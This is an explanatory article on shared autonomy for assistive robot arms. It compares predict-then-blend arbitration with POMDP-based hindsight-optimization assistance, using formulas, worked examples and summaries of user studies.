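# User studies comparing POMDP-based assistance with predict-then-blend shared control

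## Background: teleoperating a robot arm that must infer the goal

In shared autonomy, a person's commands and a robot's autonomous assistance jointly determine the robot's motion. One of its main uses is the assistive robot arm, a light arm on a wheelchair or table that lets someone with little use of their own arms pick up a cup or eat a meal. The user steers with a joystick or another simple device, and the robot adds motion to make the task easier. The robot usually isn't given the user's goal, so it must infer the goal to add the right motion.

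A robot arm that must infer the user's goal can help in two main ways. It can predict the single most likely goal and blend its own motion towards that goal with the user's command, an approach called predict-then-blend. Or it can choose motions that help with every plausible goal at once, which researchers formalise as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. Roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University compared the two approaches in user studies. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) reports a study in which people grasped objects with a robot arm under each method. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) adds a harder task, in which people steered an arm with a fork towards bites of food.

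### Degrees of freedom and control modes

A robot hand has six degrees of freedom, three for position and three for orientation, and opening and closing the fingers adds a seventh. A joystick has only two, or three if the stick also twists. Users therefore usually operate the arm through modal control, in which the joystick moves one group of the arm's degrees of freedom at a time and a button press, called a mode switch, selects a different group.

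A baseline condition in *LAMS* (2025), a study of automatic mode switching, divides the arm's motions into four groups for a two-axis joystick. The first moves the hand forward, back, left and right; the second covers up and down, plus roll; the third covers pitch and yaw; and the fourth opens and closes the gripper. One button cycles through the groups, so a user who has just raised the hand and wants to slide it sideways has to press three times. Curved motions are harder because they need several axes at once. In *Development of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control System for Assistive Robotic Manipulators* (2022), opening a cabinet door was the most difficult subtask for everyone, including people with experience of robot arms.

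*Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching* (Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2016) gives the best-known estimate of the burden of mode switching. The researchers first interviewed three people who used the JACO, Kinova's wheelchair-mounted arm, every day at home. Basic tasks such as eating took so many separate movements that they often gave up and relied on their caregivers. The users also found it hard to remember which mode the arm was in.

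The same researchers then had six able-bodied people dial 911, pour water from a pitcher and unscrew a jar with a similar Kinova arm and a three-axis joystick. Mode switching took 17.4% of execution time on average, which Javdani (2017) cites in his doctoral thesis, *Acting under Uncertainty for Information Gathering and Shared Autonomy*, as a reason to automate the switches. The figure includes some thinking as well as button pressing, because Herlant and colleagues counted all the time the joystick stood still before and after a switch. A single switch took between about one and three seconds, depending on the pair of modes. The users did not get significantly faster with practice, over half an hour and more than 100 switches on average.

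The sample was only six people, but the share was fairly steady across users and tasks. A project poster, *Learning Control Sharing Strategies for Assistive Cyber-physical Systems*, gives a similar figure of about 15%, also for able-bodied users. People who find a button hard to press may well lose more. *Point and Go* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) still describes mode switching as the standard way to control wheelchair-mounted arms. Its eleven participants, none of them disabled, averaged 111.9 seconds, 11.1 mode switches and 52.7 pauses per trial when doing kitchen tasks with mode switching.

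### From direct teleoperation to full autonomy

In direct teleoperation the robot executes only the user's commands, so the whole burden described above falls on the user. Full autonomy is the other extreme. The robot plans and carries out the entire motion, but someone still has to supply the goal. A voice command or a click on a screen may be enough when there are few options, but Javdani points out that many goals lie on a continuum (where to put an object down, how large a bite to cut) and that earlier research found explicit instructions made for poor collaboration. Herlant and colleagues also note that user satisfaction often drops when a system reduces the person to choosing from a list of goals.

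Many designs lie in between. Surgical robots use virtual fixtures, which confine an instrument to a path such as a straight line while the surgeon supplies the movement. Automatic mode switching changes modes for the user, who still does all the steering. Some systems let the user steer until a predictor is confident enough of the goal, then finish the task alone. These designs differ in control authority, the degree to which the user rather than the robot determines the motion. Predict-then-blend and POMDP-based assistance are also intermediate designs, because the user can give commands throughout and the robot keeps adjusting its contribution in response.

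### Goals, targets and belief

A goal is what the user wants, such as a cup or a particular bite of food. A target is one pose of the hand or fork that achieves it. The distinction matters because a person who wants a ball rarely cares from which side the hand closes on it. In an illustration by Javdani and colleagues, one ball has 16 targets, each a different grasp. When their system works out how costly it would be to reach the ball from the hand's present position, it takes the cost of the cheapest grasp:

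$$V_g(x) = \min_{\kappa} V_\kappa(x)$$

Here $x$ is the pose of the hand, $g$ is the goal, $\kappa$ (kappa) is one of the goal's targets, and $V$ is the remaining cost. The user can then approach from any side, and the grasp with the lowest remaining cost can change along the way.

The robot represents its uncertainty as a belief, a probability distribution over the user's possible goals. Commands are the evidence that changes it. If a cup stands to the left and a block to the right, a push to the left makes good sense for someone who wants the cup and little sense for someone who wants the block. Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic:

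$$b_{\text{new}}(g) = \frac{P(u \mid x, g)\, b(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(u \mid x, g')\, b(g')}$$

The update multiplies the old belief in each goal, $b(g)$, by the probability that a person with that goal would have given the command $u$, then divides by the denominator so that the new beliefs add up to one.

What remains is a model of the user that supplies those probabilities. The one in these studies assumes that people tend to act efficiently but not perfectly, so that cheaper actions towards a goal are more probable. With a finite set of commands, a simplified version is:

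$$P(u \mid x, g) = \frac{e^{-Q_g(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{-Q_g(x,u')}}$$

where $Q_g(x,u)$ is the cost of giving command $u$ now and then heading for $g$ as cheaply as possible. Each extra unit of cost makes a command about 2.7 times less probable. This model comes from maximum-entropy inverse optimal control, a technique for working out from a person's behaviour what costs they seem to be minimising.

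Suppose the cup is three steps ahead of the hand and three to the left, the block is three ahead and three to the right, and each step has a cost of 0.5. Reaching either object takes six steps, for a total cost of 3. A step in the wrong direction adds two steps, one out and one back, and raises the total cost to 4. The robot starts with a belief of 0.50 that each object is the goal, and the user can push left, forward or right.

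| Command | Total cost if the goal is the cup | Total cost if the goal is the block | Probability if the goal is the cup | Probability if the goal is the block | New belief in the cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 | 4 | 0.422 | 0.155 | 0.73 |
| Forward | 3 | 3 | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.50 |
| Right | 4 | 3 | 0.155 | 0.422 | 0.27 |

One push to the left raises the robot's belief that the user wants the cup from 0.50 to 0.73, a second raises it to 0.88, and a third to 0.95. A push forward doesn't change it, because forward is an equally good move for both objects. A user who starts by going forward can therefore cover half the distance without giving the robot any evidence about which object to help with. The same thing happens on a crowded table, where one command may suit several objects almost equally well.

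The experiments used continuous motion and a cost function that the researchers wrote by hand. The cost per moment is constant far from a target and, within a set distance, shrinks in proportion to the distance that remains. As a result, commands given far from the objects shift the belief about the goal according to how much progress they make, and lingering close to one object is evidence that it is the goal.

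The predictor counts only the user's commands as evidence of the goal, not the robot's own movement. Otherwise, if the robot moved towards the cup on a guess, that movement would raise the predictor's confidence in the cup without any new evidence from the user. The predictor also assumes that people steer as if they had no assistance. This simplifies the computation, but it is false of anyone who has learned to let the robot do part of the work.

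### What the experiments measure

Completion time is the most obvious measure. In the grasping study, it was measured from a fixed starting pose until the hand closed. Total joystick input is how far the user moved the stick during a trial, and it serves as a proxy for physical effort. It is a poor measure of mental effort, since a user may be concentrating hard with the stick at rest. If the interface has modes, researchers can also count mode switches. Success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the goal, and it affects how completion times should be interpreted. Javdani and colleagues discarded failed grasps and had users repeat them, so their times describe only successful grasps.

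The remaining measures are subjective. On a Likert scale, participants rate their agreement with a statement such as "I felt in control", here from 1 to 7. In a ranking, they put the methods in order of preference. Ratings can show that someone likes two methods almost equally, which a ranking hides, but a ranking makes participants choose between methods they would score the same.

Both studies used a within-subjects design, in which every participant tried every method. This compares each person with themselves, which is useful because people differ widely in how well they handle a joystick. But participants improve with practice, which favors whichever method comes last. Counterbalancing spreads this advantage across the methods by varying their order between participants. In the grasping study, half the users did all their trials with one method first, and half began with the other. Counterbalancing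 cannot correct for uneven carry-over, as when practice with the first method helps people use the second more than practice with the second helps them use the first.

A repeated-measures test suits this design because it compares each user's results across methods. Suppose one user takes 20 seconds with one method and 16 with the other, while a slower user takes 40 and 34. The users differ far more than the methods do, so a test that treated all four times as unrelated would barely detect the difference between methods. A repeated-measures test removes the differences between people and checks whether the savings, 4 and 6 seconds, are consistent enough that chance is a poor explanation. For times and joystick input, the studies used a repeated-measures analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares the variation between methods with the variation that remains after individual differences are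 removed.

By convention, a result is significant if a difference at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when the methods are equal. That threshold is too lenient when researchers run many tests. Four methods make six pairs, and six independent tests at 5% have about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. Researchers therefore use a stricter standard, called a correction for multiple comparisons. The Holm-Bonferroni procedure, which Javdani and colleagues used in the later paper, limits the chance of even one false alarm. With six tests, the strongest result has to pass a threshold of 0.05 divided by six, the next 0.05 divided by five, and so on until one fails. The 2015 paper used the more permissive Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that pass. Under either procedure, a non-significant result does not prove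 that two methods are equal. With only ten participants, as in the grasping study, a test could easily miss a real difference in preference.

The two approaches differ on what the robot should do while its belief is still spread over several goals. Under predict-then-blend, the user stays in control until the robot can confidently predict one goal. Javdani and colleagues argue that this may happen only when the user has nearly reached the goal, so the robot should start helping earlier, with motion that serves all the plausible goals.

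## The case for predicting one goal and blending

People who prefer blending regard the delay criticised by Javdani and colleagues as a safeguard, because they think users should steer until the robot has identified their goal. Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa developed this position at Carnegie Mellon University, and Srinivasa later co-wrote the papers that argue for the POMDP-based alternative.

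### The arbitration formula

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, divide assistance into prediction and arbitration. The robot predicts what the user is trying to do, and an arbitration rule then sets how much the user's command and the robot's command each count in the executed motion $a$:

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,u + \alpha\,r$$

Here $u$ is the user's command, $r$ is the command that would take the arm towards the predicted goal, and $\alpha$ is the robot's share, from 0 (direct teleoperation) to 1 (full autonomy). Suppose the user's command would move the hand straight ahead at 10 cm per second, and the robot's would move it 6 cm ahead and 8 cm left each second, towards the predicted cup. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the hand moves 9 cm ahead and 2 cm left each second. With $\alpha = 0.75$, it moves 7 cm ahead and 6 cm left.

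Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation*, describe a cheap way to predict the goal. For each candidate $g$, the robot takes the user's path so far, continues it to $g$ as efficiently as possible, and compares the total cost with that of the best path from the start:

$$P(g \mid \text{path}) \propto P(g)\, e^{-D_g}, \qquad D_g = C_{\text{so far}} + C_{\text{rest}}(g) - C_{\text{direct}}(g)$$

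The $C$ terms are costs, so $D_g$ is the cost of the detour the user would have made if $g$ were the goal. A large $D_g$ makes $g$ unlikely. The robot picks the most probable goal, and $r$ depends only on that goal. If the robot assigns probability 0.51 to the cup and 0.49 to the block, $r$ is the same as if it were certain of the cup, and only $\alpha$ can reflect the uncertainty.

$\alpha$ can depend on how far the hand is from the goal or from the nearest object, or on a switch that the user operates. Dragan and Srinivasa propose making it depend on how good the prediction is. They call a rule timid if $\alpha$ stays small even when the robot is confident, and aggressive if $\alpha$ can be large even when the robot has little reason to trust its prediction.

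Many older forms of assistance fit the formula once $r$ and $\alpha$ are chosen to match, as Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Assitive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, point out:

| Form of assistance | Robot's command $r$ | Robot's share $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover near the goal | The motion that completes the grasp | 0 until the hand is close enough, then 1 |
| Robot control of one aspect of the motion | The rotation that keeps a cylinder lined up with its socket | 1 for orientation, 0 for position |
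| Adaptive virtual fixture | Motion along the path the user seems to be following | Rises with the probability of that path, up to a maximum below 1 |
| Potential field | A pull towards the goal or a push away from an obstacle | Varies with the strength of the field |

The formula rules out very little, because any motion fits it if $\alpha$ is 1 and $r$ is that motion. Predict-then-blend differs from POMDP-based assistance because it also requires $r$ to aim at a single predicted goal.

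### Reasons for blending

The main argument for blending is that it limits the effect of the robot's mistakes. While the robot's confidence is low, $\alpha$ is close to zero and the arm does what the user commands, so a bad guess hardly affects the motion. The user can also resist a confident mistake, provided $\alpha$ isn't too high. If the user pushes right at full speed and the robot pulls left at full speed, an $\alpha$ of 0.4 still leaves the hand moving right at a fifth of full speed. Above 0.5, the hand moves left. Keeping $\alpha$ below 1 may therefore not be enough to protect the user.

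Blending also needs little computation. The robot compares a few path costs for each goal, then needs one path to its chosen goal, which almost any existing motion planner can supply. Javdani and colleagues acknowledge that solving the POMDP exactly is intractable, so their approach requires an approximation. The size of blending's advantage depends on how much computation that approximation needs.

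Blending also had a long record in working systems. Trautman (2015), a critic of blending, describes it in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* as the de facto standard for shared control and lists eight wheelchair papers that use it. It remains common. In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026) reviewed 195 papers published between 2020 and 2024 and classed 32 as input blending, second only to the 41 that used optimization.

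Blending had a good record in general, but studies disagreed about how strongly the robot should help. A study by You and Hauser found that users preferred more autonomous assistance. Kim and colleagues, who worked with people with spinal cord injuries, found that users preferred a manual mode even though it took more mental effort. Dragan and Srinivasa suspected that both results were right, and that the right amount of help depended on how hard the task was and whether the robot had predicted the user's goal correctly.

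### The study of timid and aggressive assistance

*Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces* (Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee, 2013) gives the fullest account of the experiment that tested this idea. Eight students, four men and four women aged 18 to 28, operated HERB, a robot with two seven-jointed arms on a wheeled base. All of them were familiar with robots or video games, but none had used this system. The interface tracked the user's posture and mapped it onto the robot's arm, so there was no joystick and no mode switching.

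Two objects stood on a table, and the user always had to grasp the farther one. The researchers varied three things:

- In easy tasks the object was within comfortable reach, and in hard tasks it was at the limit of what the interface could reach.
- In trials with a right prediction, the researchers told the robot the goal. In trials with a wrong one, the robot assumed that the user wanted whichever object was closer, and it kept heading for the nearer object until the user had clearly moved towards the other.
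- In the timid mode, the robot's share grew with its confidence but levelled off before full control. In the aggressive mode, the robot took over completely as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. Confidence in both modes depended on how close the user's input was to the predicted object.

Each user did every combination once, for eight trials per person and 64 in all. Before the trials, everyone practised a simple pickup three times without assistance. The researchers balanced the order of tasks and modes. They recorded completion times and asked users to rate, on a seven-point scale, which mode they preferred for each type of task.

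| Task | Prediction | Faster mode | Preferred mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Right | About equal | Users split evenly |
| Easy | Wrong | Timid | Timid |
| Hard | Right | Aggressive, for every user | Aggressive, for every user |
| Hard | Wrong | Timid | Timid |

The average trial took about 28 seconds. Hard tasks took 22.9 seconds longer than easy ones (F(1,53) = 18.45, p < 0.001), and trials with a wrong prediction took 30.1 seconds longer than those with a right one (F(1,53) = 31.88, p < 0.001). Aggressive trials took 19.4 seconds longer than timid ones (F(1,53) = 13.2, p = 0.001). F is the test statistic of the analysis of variance, and a larger F is stronger evidence of an effect.

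The robot was wrong in half the trials by design, so the 19.4 seconds does not show that timid assistance is generally faster. Dragan and colleagues calculated that the aggressive mode would be faster overall if the robot were wrong less than 16% of the time. That threshold implies that aggressive assistance lost about five times as much time on a wrong prediction as it saved on a right one. The results are good evidence for caution when the robot is unsure, and they show that a sufficiently accurate predictor would justify much stronger help.

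Aggressiveness and correctness interacted significantly, with timid assistance being faster when the prediction was wrong. The three-way interaction with task difficulty was not significant (F(1,53) = 2.63, p = 0.11), although the researchers call it marginally significant and expected it to strengthen with more users. The evidence that difficulty changes the value of aggressive help therefore comes mostly from the hard trials with a correct prediction, where all eight users were faster with the aggressive mode and preferred it.

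Preferences broadly followed the times, with a correlation of 0.66 (p < 0.001). But the 32 ratings came from only eight people, so the p-value overstates how certain the relationship is. Some users had much stronger preferences than the difference in time would suggest. On easy tasks, when the robot's prediction was right, some chose the timid mode although it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the robot's motion in the aggressive mode without realising they were no longer in control, and thought the robot was matching their movements very well.

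Users said they stopped trusting the aggressive mode after seeing the robot make a mistake, and that they couldn't tell from its motion whether it was right. Everyone did trials with and without mistakes, so earlier mistakes may have lowered the ratings of aggressive assistance even in trials where the robot was right.

Based on this study, later researchers expected people to accept less control when the task is hard and the help is correct. If so, people should like strong assistance more for a difficult task such as feeding than for simple grasping. A case in *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) partly fits. A man with quadriplegia who was an expert at operating robot arms finished tasks about 16% faster with assistance, but still ranked direct teleoperation first. He rated the workload of teleoperation on the real arm at 27.5 out of 100, about half the average among the study's able-bodied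 users, so the task was probably easy for him. But difficulty can't explain why he also preferred teleoperation in simulation, where two of the three forms of assistance lowered his workload.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) conclude in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* that arbitration should depend on the robot's confidence in itself, its confidence in the user, and the particular user. The experiment supports that advice about setting $\alpha$, but it doesn't show that blending is better than the alternatives, because every test trial used blending at one of two strengths.

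### Averaging two safe paths into a collision

Trautman objects that the average of two sensible commands may not be sensible. Suppose a box 20 cm wide stands between the hand and the goal. The user means to pass 15 cm to the left of the box's centre, and the robot has planned a path 15 cm to the right. Both paths clear the box by 5 cm, but an equal blend runs into the middle of it. Any fixed $\alpha$ between about 0.17 and 0.83 produces a path that hits the box. Below that range the user gets almost no help, and above it the robot overrides the user's safe choice.

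The problem is that the robot commits to one path before it takes the user's path into account. Trautman proposes that it instead keep every safe route as a candidate and weigh each by its merits and by how closely it agrees with what the user seems to want. In the example, the robot would then help the user go around the left side. He proves that linear blending gives the best compromise between agreement, safety and efficiency when the user's likely paths and the robot's each cluster around a single route. It generally doesn't when either set of paths forms several separate clusters.

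He also objects that methods like Dragan and Srinivasa's use the same evidence twice. The user's commands help determine the predicted goal, and therefore the robot's command. The formula then blends the user's commands in again.

These are mathematical arguments about vehicles moving through crowds, and Trautman ran no experiments. He concedes that blending is optimal when the two paths lie close together, as they often will when a hand reaches across an open table. He also wasn't arguing for the POMDP-based wheelchairs of the time. They planned only the next available step to keep the computation manageable, and he thought this made it impossible for them to help anyone through a crowd.

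A defender of blending can reply that the robot doesn't have to stick to its first path. Dragan and Srinivasa's robot updates its prediction at every time step, so once the user has moved far enough to the left, a new plan will probably go left as well. This works if $\alpha$ is low while the user is choosing a side. But if there is only one object behind the box, the robot may be certain of the goal, and so set a high $\alpha$, while planning to go round the wrong side.

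Another reply is to lower $\alpha$ whenever the two commands disagree. Zhou and colleagues tested such a rule with an arm whose own commands came from a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. Their rule sets

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-6\cos\theta}}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the user's command and the robot's. If they point the same way, the robot gets more than 99% of the control, and if they point in opposite directions, the user does.

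In simulation, fourteen able-bodied people succeeded in 75% of attempts with this rule, compared with 44% with either a fixed equal blend or direct teleoperation. The researchers think the equal blend did badly partly because one task required the user to keep pushing directly against the model. On a real arm, with thirteen people, even the equal blend raised success from 34.5% to 64.3%. The best result on the arm, 77.4%, came from a rule that replaced the robot's command entirely with the user's whenever the user gave one.

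However, agreement-based blending doesn't solve the problem of the box. If the user heads diagonally left and the robot diagonally right, their commands are at right angles, so $\cos\theta$ is zero and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The sideways motions cancel, and the hand goes straight ahead. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this kind of failure and suggest users can escape by steering back the way they came.

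Other systems change where the blending happens. *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle* describes a wheelchair that combines the user's input with the robot's when choosing the next local destination, so the motor commands needn't be averages. Maeda (2022), in *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation*, uses no explicit $\alpha$. The user's input pushes the arm away from a planned motion, and the arm gradually returns towards it.

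Most work still focuses on choosing a better $\alpha$. In *Learning Arbitration for Shared Autonomy by Hindsight Data Aggregation*, Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2019) learn a rule for setting $\alpha$ from data, and Luo, Zolotas and colleagues let users edit the rule in virtual reality. The rule in *BlenDAgger* (2026) gives the person more control when the two commands diverge, when the robot's situation is unlike its training data, or when the person pushes hard.

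### When no known goal fits

Any rule that bases $\alpha$ on the belief has a problem when the user wants something that isn't on the robot's list of goals. Bayes' rule makes the beliefs add up to one even when every goal explains the user's commands poorly. Suppose the robot starts with equal belief in two goals, and the commands have a probability of 0.001 under one and 0.00001 under the other. Its belief in the better one will be 99%, and it will confidently help the user toward a goal they don't want.

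Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, deal with this by measuring how well the best goal explains the commands in absolute terms. Their confidence $\beta$ uses the detour cost $D_g$ from the prediction formula:

$$\beta_g = \frac{tk}{2(\lambda + D_g)}, \qquad \alpha = 1 - \min(1, 1/\beta_g)$$

Here $t$ is the number of time steps so far, $k$ is the number of dimensions in a command, and $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the estimate finite when there is no detour. Zurek and colleagues use $\alpha$ for the user's share, so the second equation reverses their notation. A confidence of 4 gives the robot three quarters of the control, and a confidence of 1 or below gives the user all of it. If the confidence is low for every known goal, the robot can ask for demonstrations and add the new task to its list.

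Eleven people tested the method on a simulated JACO arm, which they controlled from a keyboard because the pandemic ruled out laboratory work. With a known goal, the method did about as well as ordinary blending and beat unassisted control on effort (p < 0.0001) and accuracy (p = 0.0013). When users had to reach an unknown goal or pour from a cup, which the robot hadn't learned to do, they needed less effort (p = 0.0005) and followed the intended path more closely (p = 0.005) than with ordinary blending. The method was almost the same as having no assistance before the robot had learned the new tasks, but it reduced the effort needed for both after five demonstrations of each.

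The method can mistake a very clumsy user with a known goal for someone attempting a new task, and then withdraw help from a person who may need it most. Zurek and colleagues argue that POMDP-based assistance also interferes when the user's goal isn't on its list, because it plans only for listed goals, but they didn't include such a method in their experiment.

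## The case for assisting towards all plausible goals

A robot can choose a useful action while it is still unsure of the user's goal. If a cup and a block are both at the far side of a table, moving the robot's hand across the table helps whichever one the user wants. Javdani builds his thesis on this idea, which he sums up as "not all uncertainty is problematic". In one of his examples, a robot can press a button on a microwave without knowing exactly where the microwave is, provided that one push would hit the button in every likely position. Similarly, a robot helping someone eat can turn the fork and bring it closer to the food before it knows which bite the person wants.

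Assistance that serves several goals at once is a form of hedging. In the user studies, "policy method" refers to this kind of assistance and "blend method" refers to predict-then-blend.

### An early version with a mouse

*Recognition, prediction, and planning for assisted teleoperation of freeform tasks* (Hauser, 2013) describes a forerunner of this approach, in which users controlled a robot arm in six dimensions with a two-dimensional mouse. The robot estimated both the type of task the user had in mind and its details, such as the exact point to reach, so the possible goals weren't limited to a short list. In simulations, the arm reached its targets faster and followed paths more closely than with comparable techniques.

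Hauser's planner looks for the trajectory with the lowest expected cost under the current belief, follows it for a while, then updates the belief and plans again. It measures cost as squared distance, which makes hedging easy to compute:

$$\sum_g b(g)\,\lVert x-g\rVert^2 = \lVert x-\bar g\rVert^2 + \text{constant}$$

Here $\bar g$ is the average position of the goals, weighted by belief, so the robot can aim for it. If two objects are 20 cm apart and equally likely, the robot aims for the midpoint. If the odds are 80/20, it aims for a point 4 cm short of the likelier object.

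Javdani and colleagues wanted a method that would work with other cost functions. They also objected that Hauser's planner chose each trajectory as if the user would provide no further information, whereas their own method assumes nearly the opposite.

### The POMDP formulation

Javdani and colleagues describe the problem with four ingredients:

- The state $s = (x, g)$ combines the pose of the hand, which the robot knows, with the user's goal, which it doesn't. The goal belongs to a finite list and stays the same throughout the task.
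- The robot's action $a$ is a velocity for the hand.
- The user's commands $u$ are the observations. The robot uses them to update its belief by Bayes' rule.
- The cost $C(s,u,a)$ is what the robot tries to keep low. It depends on the goal, the user's command and the robot's action.

At each step the user gives a command, and the robot updates its belief and then acts. The ideal policy would minimise the expected total cost over the rest of the task. In a standard POMDP the cost doesn't depend on the observation, which here is the user's command. Javdani and colleagues included the command in the cost to penalise the robot for departing from it, because earlier work suggested that people prefer to stay in control.

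*Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists three things the formulation requires the robot to know in advance: the possible goals, how a user with each goal would behave, and how actions change the state. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) stresses that the list of goals is critical for any kind of shared autonomy.

Solving the POMDP exactly is intractable because the robot would have to consider every sequence of commands the user might give later, the belief each sequence would produce, and its own best response to each belief. Javdani reports that even approximate POMDP solvers that could handle continuous actions needed several seconds to choose an action, which is far too slow for joystick control.

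### Hindsight optimization

The shortcut that Javdani and colleagues chose goes back to Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. It has two names, QMDP and hindsight optimization. The robot scores each action as if it would learn the user's goal at the very next step:

$$Q(b,u,a) = \sum_g b(g)\,Q_g(x,u,a)$$

$Q_g(x,u,a)$ is the cost of taking action $a$ now and then finishing the task in the best way for goal $g$. For each action, the robot adds up this cost across all goals, weighted by its belief in each goal, and it takes the action with the lowest total.

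Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to the user wanting the cup and 0.3 to the user wanting the block. Its first possible action would lead to a cost of 10 if the user wants the cup and 14 if the user wants the block. Its second would lead to costs of 11 and 9. A robot that assumed the user wanted the cup would take the first action. Under the hindsight rule, the first action has an expected cost of 11.2 and the second 10.4, so the robot takes the second, which is slightly worse for the cup and much better for the block.

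The rule is optimistic. Knowing the goal can only help, so the estimated cost is never higher than the true cost of acting under uncertainty:

$$\sum_g b(g)\,V_g(x) \le V^*(b)$$

where $V^*(b)$ is the lowest expected cost that the robot could really achieve. Imagine the hand midway between two objects 20 cm apart, at even odds. The hindsight estimate of the remaining distance is 10 cm, because the robot expects to know which way to turn. If the user gave no further sign, the robot would have to try one object and, half the time, cross over to the other, for an average of 20 cm. An error like this does no harm if it leaves the actions in the right order, since the robot only needs to know which action is best.

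The rule still requires a value for $Q_g$, which depends on what the user does after the next step. Javdani considers four ways to estimate this value. The robot could simulate many random futures in which both it and the user act, or a single future in which the user always gives the most likely command. It could also assume that the user finishes the task alone, or that the user stops giving commands and the robot finishes alone, which Javdani calls "robot takes over".

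The experiments used "robot takes over", in which the robot calculates its costs as though the user were about to let go of the joystick. With a simple cost function, the robot can then calculate the remaining cost from a formula, and errors in its model of the user don't affect that calculation, although they still affect the belief. But this assumption fits poorly with the main defence of hindsight optimization, which is that the user keeps giving commands.

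The whole system ran 50 times a second, which removes most of blending's computational advantage, at least when there are few goals and the cost function is this simple.

### The cost function

For a hand at distance $d$ from a target, the hand-written cost in both joystick studies is, per unit of time,

$$C(d) = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } d > \delta \\ c\,d/\delta & \text{if } d \le \delta \end{cases}$$

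where $c$ is a constant and $\delta$ is the distance at which the cost begins to fall. Javdani based it on how people steer: they move quickly and steadily while they are far from an object, then slow down to line up the hand. He and his colleagues regarded it as a baseline and expected that a cost that also took account of collisions might do better.

If the robot takes over and moves straight to the target at speed $v$, adding up the cost along the way gives

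$$V(d) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{c}{v}\left(d - \dfrac{\delta}{2}\right) & \text{if } d > \delta \\[2ex] \dfrac{c}{v}\cdot\dfrac{d^2}{2\delta} & \text{if } d \le \delta \end{cases}$$

The robot moves in the direction that reduces the expected value of this cost fastest, so the slope of $V$ determines how strongly each goal attracts the hand. Beyond $\delta$ the slope is constant, and the attraction has full strength however far away the goal is. Within $\delta$ it weakens in proportion to the distance and reaches zero at the target, which lets the user make the final adjustments. The assistance is the sum of these pulls, weighted by belief:

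$$a^* = \sum_g b(g)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{d_g}{\delta}\right) n_g$$

Here $n_g$ is the unit vector from the hand to the goal, and $a^*$ is a fraction of the robot's full assisting speed. When the user might want either a cup or a block, the robot takes both into account. It doesn't do this for two grasps of the same cup, because a goal's cost depends only on its lowest-cost grasp.

### An example with two goals

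In this example, the hand is at (0, 0) and two objects are at (−0.1, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.5), in metres, half a metre ahead and 10 cm to either side. We set $\delta$ to 10 cm.

Both objects are 51 cm away, well beyond $\delta$, so each attracts the hand at full strength. The arrow towards the right-hand object is (0.196, 0.981), and the arrow towards the left-hand one is (−0.196, 0.981). When the two objects are equally likely to be the user's goal, the sideways parts cancel and the robot still moves straight ahead at 0.98 of full speed.

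| Position of the hand | Belief in the left object | Belief in the right object | Pull to the right | Pull forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.98 |
| (0, 0) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| (0, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.71 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0 |

When the belief shifts to 80/20, the robot is also pulled gently to the right, while the forward pull stays the same. At (0, 0.4) the objects lie at 45 degrees to either side, so more of each pull is sideways and cancels out. Midway between the objects, no motion brings the robot closer to both. If the belief is still even there, the robot stops and the user has to choose.

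At the midpoint, the policy method behaves much like blending because it helps with the more likely goal in proportion to its confidence. Javdani and colleagues make the same comparison for two goals, measuring confidence as the difference between the two beliefs. At 80/20 that difference is 0.6, matching the pull in the last row. The methods differ most at the start, where hedging gives almost full assistance at zero confidence. This advantage depends on how the goals are arranged, and hedging would not have it if the hand began between the objects.

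Hedging makes the path slightly longer than it would be if the goal were known from the start. Suppose the user wants the right-hand object, and the robot becomes certain of this once the hand has moved 40 cm forward. Going straight ahead and then turning takes 54.1 cm, compared with 51.0 cm for going directly to the object. A robot that guessed wrong and set off for the left-hand object would need 61.4 cm. At even odds, guessing takes 56.2 cm on average, which is longer than going straight ahead first. Guessing gives a shorter average path only if it is right at least about 70% of the time.

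A designer can use the whole belief without wanting the robot to help early. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes BRACE, a system whose assistance depends on the full belief. In its user studies, the level of assistance rose from about 0.28 when the user's intent was ambiguous to about 0.74 as the robot became more confident. The paper argues that a robot should help as little as possible while intent is unclear, so that users can explore their options without fighting the system. In the two-object example, a robot following that advice would hold back the forward motion even though both goals require it. The disagreement is partly about values, because an early push forward saves effort but also moves the arm before the user has shown where it should go.

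### Why the robot never moves just to learn the goal

A general POMDP solution sometimes includes actions whose only purpose is to gain information. A robot might pause, or move to one side to see whether the user corrects it. With hindsight optimization, the robot never acts for that reason. The method assumes that the robot will learn the goal at the next step whatever it does, so a detour adds time without any benefit. The approximation therefore does badly at tasks that require deliberate information gathering.

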